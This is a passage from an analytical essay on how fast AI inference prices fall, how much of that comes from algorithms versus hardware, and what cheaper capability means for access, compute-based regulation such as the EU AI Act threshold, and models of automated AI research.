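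Zhu's result doesn't refute Roodman's, because a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model sees a much faster fall in price than the market average, and Roodman measures cost per question instead of price per token. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task and found no clear fall. However, Zhu applied token counts measured once, in mid-2026, to earlier months, and had data for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. Zhu says the estimate can't test Epoch AI's result.

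Possible benchmark contamination, meaning that models saw test material in training, is a more worrying problem for all of these studies. Zhu found signs consistent with it in six of the nine linking benchmarks that the test could assess. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but under two of three statistical treatments it reduced the estimated yearly fall in log price by 0.40 to 0.51, which is more than half of the estimate in at least one of them. If a cheap new model passes a threshold partly because it has seen the questions, the measured fall in price overstates how much the price of the underlying ability has fallen.

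### How much of the fall is algorithmic

Gundlach and colleagues try to isolate algorithmic progress in two steps. They begin with open-weight models, because competition between providers should keep markups low, as it did for the two Llama models that Erdil studied. They then remove the effect of cheaper hardware. For GPQA Diamond:

4.60 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8)

The estimate for AIME-style maths is almost the same, at 3.3-fold. The estimated role of markups is much less consistent. The fall for all models is 1.2 times the fall for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, but 2.5 times on maths. Cottier and colleagues found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained price falls, although Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused one sudden drop among mid-scoring proprietary models.

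The weak point is the choice of models. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval includes a rise in cost. After the hardware correction, the figure is 0.85, which would mean models became slightly less efficient. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers optimise models for more than the cost of one benchmark, including speed and other skills, and that cost-conscious customers choose from the frontier anyway.

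That is a good reason to use the frontier to measure prices, but a weaker reason to use it to measure algorithmic progress. An early model can join the frontier even if it is expensive, but a later one has to beat the existing models on score or cost. Even if the typical model never improved, the lowest price so far would keep falling as companies released more models and some happened to be unusually cheap for their score. The threefold estimate therefore probably overstates the progress of a typical open-weight model.

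Gundlach and colleagues point out that their figure is similar to the 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency, with hardware held constant, that Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported in 2025. But that gain covers 2023 to 2025, so if it took two years, it was about 1.8-fold a year.

Training small models for longer may also account for some of the remaining fall. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk relative to the Chinchilla optimum, which implies that parameter counts fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year for the same training compute, though the saving at equal performance is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues don't adjust for training compute, so they count any such saving as algorithmic progress.

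### Better chips for inference

The hardware correction is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues treat hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, so they multiply by 0.7. But they cite Rahman (2024), which is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. Getting 30% more performance per dollar reduces costs to 1 ÷ 1.3, or 0.77, of their previous level. Using 0.77 raises the GPQA Diamond estimate from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold.

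A finding from November 2026 shifts the estimate in the opposite direction. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates from chip sales that the computing capacity available for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is based on an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP per second, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026).

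So each unit of raw compute could support about 4.6 ÷ 2.6 = 1.8 times as much inference as a year earlier. Suppose this improvement cost buyers nothing extra and also applied in 2024 and 2025. Hardware would then have cut inference costs by 1.3 × 1.8 ≈ 2.3-fold a year, and the algorithmic part would be:

4.60 ÷ 2.3 = 2.0-fold a year (90% interval about 1.0 to 4.2)

This sensitivity check is rough because Li measured total capacity in a later period, not capacity per dollar, and buyers may have paid more for chips with better memory. It still shows that a correction based on raw compute can attribute hardware gains to algorithms, and that the estimate is sensitive to this error.

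### Where enhancements and prices overlap

Post-training enhancements are one reason prices fall. Appenzeller lists better post-training among the causes, along with thinner margins, and Gundlach and colleagues explicitly count distillation and better training data as algorithmic progress. When a developer uses either method to bring a small model up to last year's best score, the lowest price for that score falls.

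A rough rule connects the two measures. If developers choose the best mix of model size and data, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. An enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of G then lets a model with √G times fewer parameters reach the same score:

Saving per answer ≈ √CEG ÷ increase in tokens per answer

Orca, the model that learned from larger models' explanations, had a CEG of about 10 and no extra running cost. By this rule, it could match a larger model at about a third of the cost per answer. A technique with the same CEG that made answers ten times longer would make each answer about three times as expensive. The rule is approximate because many enhancements work less well on small models and developers often train small models for longer than is optimal.

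Multiplying a tenfold CEG by a 13-fold fall in price therefore does not give a valid measure of progress, because CEG is measured in training compute and price in dollars per answer. The two gains also overlap, since the price fall already includes whatever cheap models gained from fine-tuning and distillation.

Post-training enhancements and falling prices overlap only partly. Larger batches and quantisation can lower a model's price without any enhancement, so they have no CEG. A technique that uses many more tokens to raise the best available score can have a high CEG without lowering the price of any score that models had already reached.

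## What cheaper capability means for access and cost

Cheap enhancements and falling prices give more people access to existing capabilities. The companies with the largest budgets can use the same improvements to build more capable systems.

### How far behind the cheap models are

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, about seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. The record had risen to 87% by then, so the owner of such a card was still 13 points behind the best model.

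That is still Epoch AI's latest figure for consumer hardware. For open-weight models of any size, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026.

Benchmarks may make the open models look closer than they are, since developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, people who run private tests often use outside hosts for the open models, and if those hosts serve degraded versions, the private tests exaggerate the gap.

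These figures concern who can run a capable model. Someone still has to pay to train it and then choose to release it.

### Can a small training budget catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even people who train models on small budgets will eventually come close to the leaders. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. For a model with the best mix of size and data, they use this relationship between loss and training compute C:

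Loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can get below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the remaining distance to it by about 30%.

They then compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with a leader who also starts at $1,000 but spends 3.57 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year, and the leader's grows 14-fold. Their formula gives the following results:

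| Years | Leader's spending | Small developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader is already close to the floor. With an older estimate of the exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after nine or ten years.

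The gap in time, however, keeps growing in this model. The small developer needs about 19 years to reach the loss that the leader reaches in 10. Convergence therefore depends on the last small reductions in loss having little practical value.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give several reasons to believe this. When they convert loss into scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the leader's advantage grows and then disappears. It lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row. They also calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell, with a 5% error rate, which of two models predicts human writing better. The amount grows as the gap between the models shrinks, from about 13 tokens at the peak to about 80 after 15 years, which is still only a short paragraph.

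The predicted convergence is much faster for people who only want to run a model. This prediction is based on the assumption that a fixed budget per token buys a model nine times larger each year, which follows the slowest price trend in Epoch AI's 2025 study. By the square-root rule, a model nine times larger corresponds to 81 times as much training compute, before counting better training methods. At that rate, a user with a fixed budget can soon run the best model available.

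The evidence is mixed on whether cheaper models are catching up with the best ones. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens have narrowed the gap with the best models overall. But the gap looks constant or growing when models are compared by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training budget, though those data are inconclusive.

The argument also assumes that models learn from a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data let a model learn things that aren't in that text, and the paper leaves open whether its conclusion holds in that case. It also acknowledges that small differences in loss may matter more when models compete with each other.

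### Why the largest developers go first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) use similar reasoning in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* but emphasise the leaders' advantage. They combine better hardware and algorithms into a single measure, the performance that a given investment in training buys. Improving it has two effects. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given performance, so more developers can afford it. In one of their examples, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the performance that every budget can buy, including the largest. Capabilities therefore spread, but the biggest spenders keep reaching new ones first.

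In practice, large developers' lead widens because they have increased their spending faster than others and can keep their algorithmic improvements secret. Even a small lead can be very valuable when models compete directly, as in trading or law.

Pilz and colleagues agree that followers catch up when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now adds almost nothing. They disagree with *Meek Models* mainly about how common such ceilings are. Predicting human text has a ceiling by assumption, while finding security flaws or proving theorems may not have one that matters soon. The persistent lag of open-weight models fits the view that leaders stay ahead, but it is weak evidence about $1,000 training budgets because the companies behind the best open models spend far more than that.

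### Why the best performance costs more

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-setting model rose 3- to 18-fold a year across three benchmarks, while the cost of reaching any given score fell.

Both can be true because the record keeps rising. Suppose the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold, but the next improvement in the record takes 100 times as much inference. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though the old score is now ten times cheaper. An extreme case is a high-effort version of OpenAI's o3, which cost about $3,000 per task on the reasoning test ARC-AGI.

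Gundlach and colleagues also estimate how much of the progress in scores came with higher spending. They measure progress in log-odds, where a gain of 1 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. They fit the yearly trend on GPQA Diamond twice, the second time holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed:

| Models included | Observations | Yearly gain | Yearly gain at fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
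| Price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Record-setting models | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 |

On the price-performance frontier, a model with 50% accuracy would reach about 79% after a year if cost is allowed to vary, but only 66% at fixed cost. Roughly half of the measured progress therefore came with higher spending.

Among the seven record-setting models, controlling for cost makes no difference. This could mean that their progress came from better methods, but seven observations are too few to tell. In the same analysis of five record-setting models on AIME-style maths, more expensive models appear to score worse, which is more likely noise than a real effect. The paper's headline comparison, that the frontier improves 48% faster than cost-adjusted models, doesn't isolate the effect of cost either, because it compares the record-setters (1.00) with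 the larger group (0.68).

The effect of spending also varies by subject. Holding cost fixed lowers the yearly gain on the price-performance frontier only from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME-style maths and from 1.1 to 0.89 on the coding test SWE-bench Verified. In maths, models costing $0.10 to run matched the results of $1 models from about three months earlier.

Gundlach and colleagues worry that rising costs will restrict the best performance to organisations and people with large budgets. High costs also make it harder for academics to test new models independently. Running SWE-bench Verified on some models now costs thousands of dollars.

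### Paying for reasoning on every use

Toby Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the benefit of reasoning training comes from letting models write much longer answers. Those extra tokens cost money on every use, unlike the training.

Like Epoch AI, Ord compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and assumes that the newer model was built from the older one. He plots the newer model's score against the number of tokens it generates and measures how far the older model's score falls below that line. This gap is the gain from training at equal answer length, and he attributes the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

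| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| AIME-style maths | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These shares are higher than Epoch AI's estimate of about half, because Ord also counts the longer answers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes when its extended thinking is off. The split shows how much of the improvement users get only by paying for more tokens, although the evidence comes from one pair of models. Training may still have been important, since without it the older model might have gained little from writing 30 times as much.

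A second paper by Ord, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. If so, scaling up this training further will soon become impractical, and further gains will mostly require longer, more expensive answers.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the costs last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year overall. It adds that the 10,000-fold figure relies on slopes read from a few points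 on OpenAI charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and that better training algorithms can change those slopes considerably.

Epoch AI also thinks prices could fall more slowly in the future. Models may need some minimum size to be good general agents, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

Part of the rise in spending comes from models doing more work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that spending more on a larger task shouldn't count as spending more to do the same thing. A model that spends $50 on a week's work may be a better deal than one that spends $1 on an hour's. But according to the summary of Ord's essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he suspects that agents' costs are growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Epoch AI replies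 that his analysis covers only models that were the best available when they came out, so it misses how quickly the same work becomes cheaper.

Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply are compatible. A new capability can be expensive at launch and cheap later, so what matters to a user with a fixed budget is the wait:

Wait in years = ln(launch price ÷ budget) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

In an example from Epoch AI, a task that costs $50,000 at first would cost $500 after two years if prices fell tenfold a year. With a fivefold yearly fall, it would take almost three years. If launch prices also rise each year, the wait gets longer for each new capability. A user with a fixed budget then receives new capabilities at this fraction of the frontier's speed:

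1 ÷ (1 + ln(yearly rise in launch price) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price))

If launch prices rise 3- to 18-fold a year and later fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the capability available on a fixed budget improves at about 36% to 68% of the frontier's speed. This rough calculation assumes constant rates, but it is consistent with GPQA progress being half as fast at fixed cost. People on a budget would keep getting better models, but they would wait longer and longer for each to become affordable. The wait could be shorter if prices fall fastest just after a capability appears, as Roodman and Bye found.

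### Rules based on training compute

Cheap enhancements are a problem for rules that focus on large training runs. In Epoch AI's survey, Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million, which few organisations can afford. Typical fine-tuning would cost under 1% of that, or less than $500,000, and the cheapest would cost under 0.01%, or less than $5,000. A regulator who monitors large collections of chips would probably miss such fine-tuning.

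Davidson and colleagues propose that developers test models for dangerous capabilities with the best enhancements available. A model that can't carry out a cyberattack by itself may be able to do so with tools and a good scaffold.

They also suggest treating the results as a lower bound, because someone may find a better enhancement after release. A developer could leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and an evaluation threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. It is unclear how large the buffer should be, because there is little evidence on how much several enhancements improve a model when combined.

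Finally, they want oversight to continue after training. A company that runs its own model can watch how customers use it and restrict risky features. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, guidelines on the European Union's AI Act treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider, with the legal duties that brings, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission says most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold and presents the limit on obligations as support for innovation.

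| Modification | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|
| European Commission's criterion | Over 33% |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on scientific papers) | About 10% |
| Orca (learning from larger models) | About 2.5% |
| InstructGPT (human demonstrations and preferences) | About 0.3% |
| WebGPT (learning to use a web browser) | About 0.01% |
| Prompting and most scaffolds | None |

None of the enhancements in the survey would reach the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute, which would cost about $17 million for a model like GPT-4. The criterion is simple and spares many small companies from rules meant for major developers, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification changes what a model can do. For example, Minerva's large gain on competition maths took less than a third of the compute that would make someone a provider.

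The tradeoff Ruiloba Portilla measured creates a similar problem for thresholds on the original training run, because a model below the threshold may match the score of one above it if its user pays for more tokens.

Pilz and colleagues still see a reason to focus on the largest developers, who will probably encounter dangerous capabilities first. Governments could require these companies to test for such capabilities and share the results, then use the time before the capabilities spread to prepare defences. In cybersecurity, the lag of open-weight models suggests that this period is about half a year, though it may already have run out for some attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Stronger models can help defenders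 find flaws earlier, but Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may have a lasting advantage in fields such as biotechnology.

### Efficiency and automated AI research

Cheaper inference also affects how much AI research a company can automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks.

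In this model, sustained acceleration requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold up the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last. Tadepalli therefore calculates a "return" for each factor, and both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating. For efficiency:

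Efficiency return = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research input = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

These are continuous growth rates, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. The capability return is 3.45. Tadepalli bases it on the growth of METR's time horizons, the share of that growth due to software, and the spread of task lengths in METR's tests.

All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of them. Efficiency had the lower return in 80%, which makes it the more likely bottleneck. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, but in none of those in the slowest fifth.

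Tadepalli stresses that the 49% figure depends on the chosen ranges, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The efficiency rate combines the threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from prices with three estimates based on training. Using only the price-based estimate would give a return of about 1.4. If better inference chips explain more of the price fall, and algorithms contribute only a twofold gain a year, the return drops to about 0.8, so a disagreement over how to correct for hardware is enough to change the model's answer.

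Tadepalli suggests slowing efficiency progress as a way for policymakers to prevent runaway acceleration. Under the central estimate, reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would be enough. If the return is 2.52, the top of the 95% range, the reduction would have to be about 60%. Such a policy would also tend to slow the fall in prices that makes AI affordable to more people.

The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of it could hold back progress even if automated researchers were plentiful. The model also assumes that humans always keep some share of research tasks, so it doesn't cover the case where AI takes over all of them.
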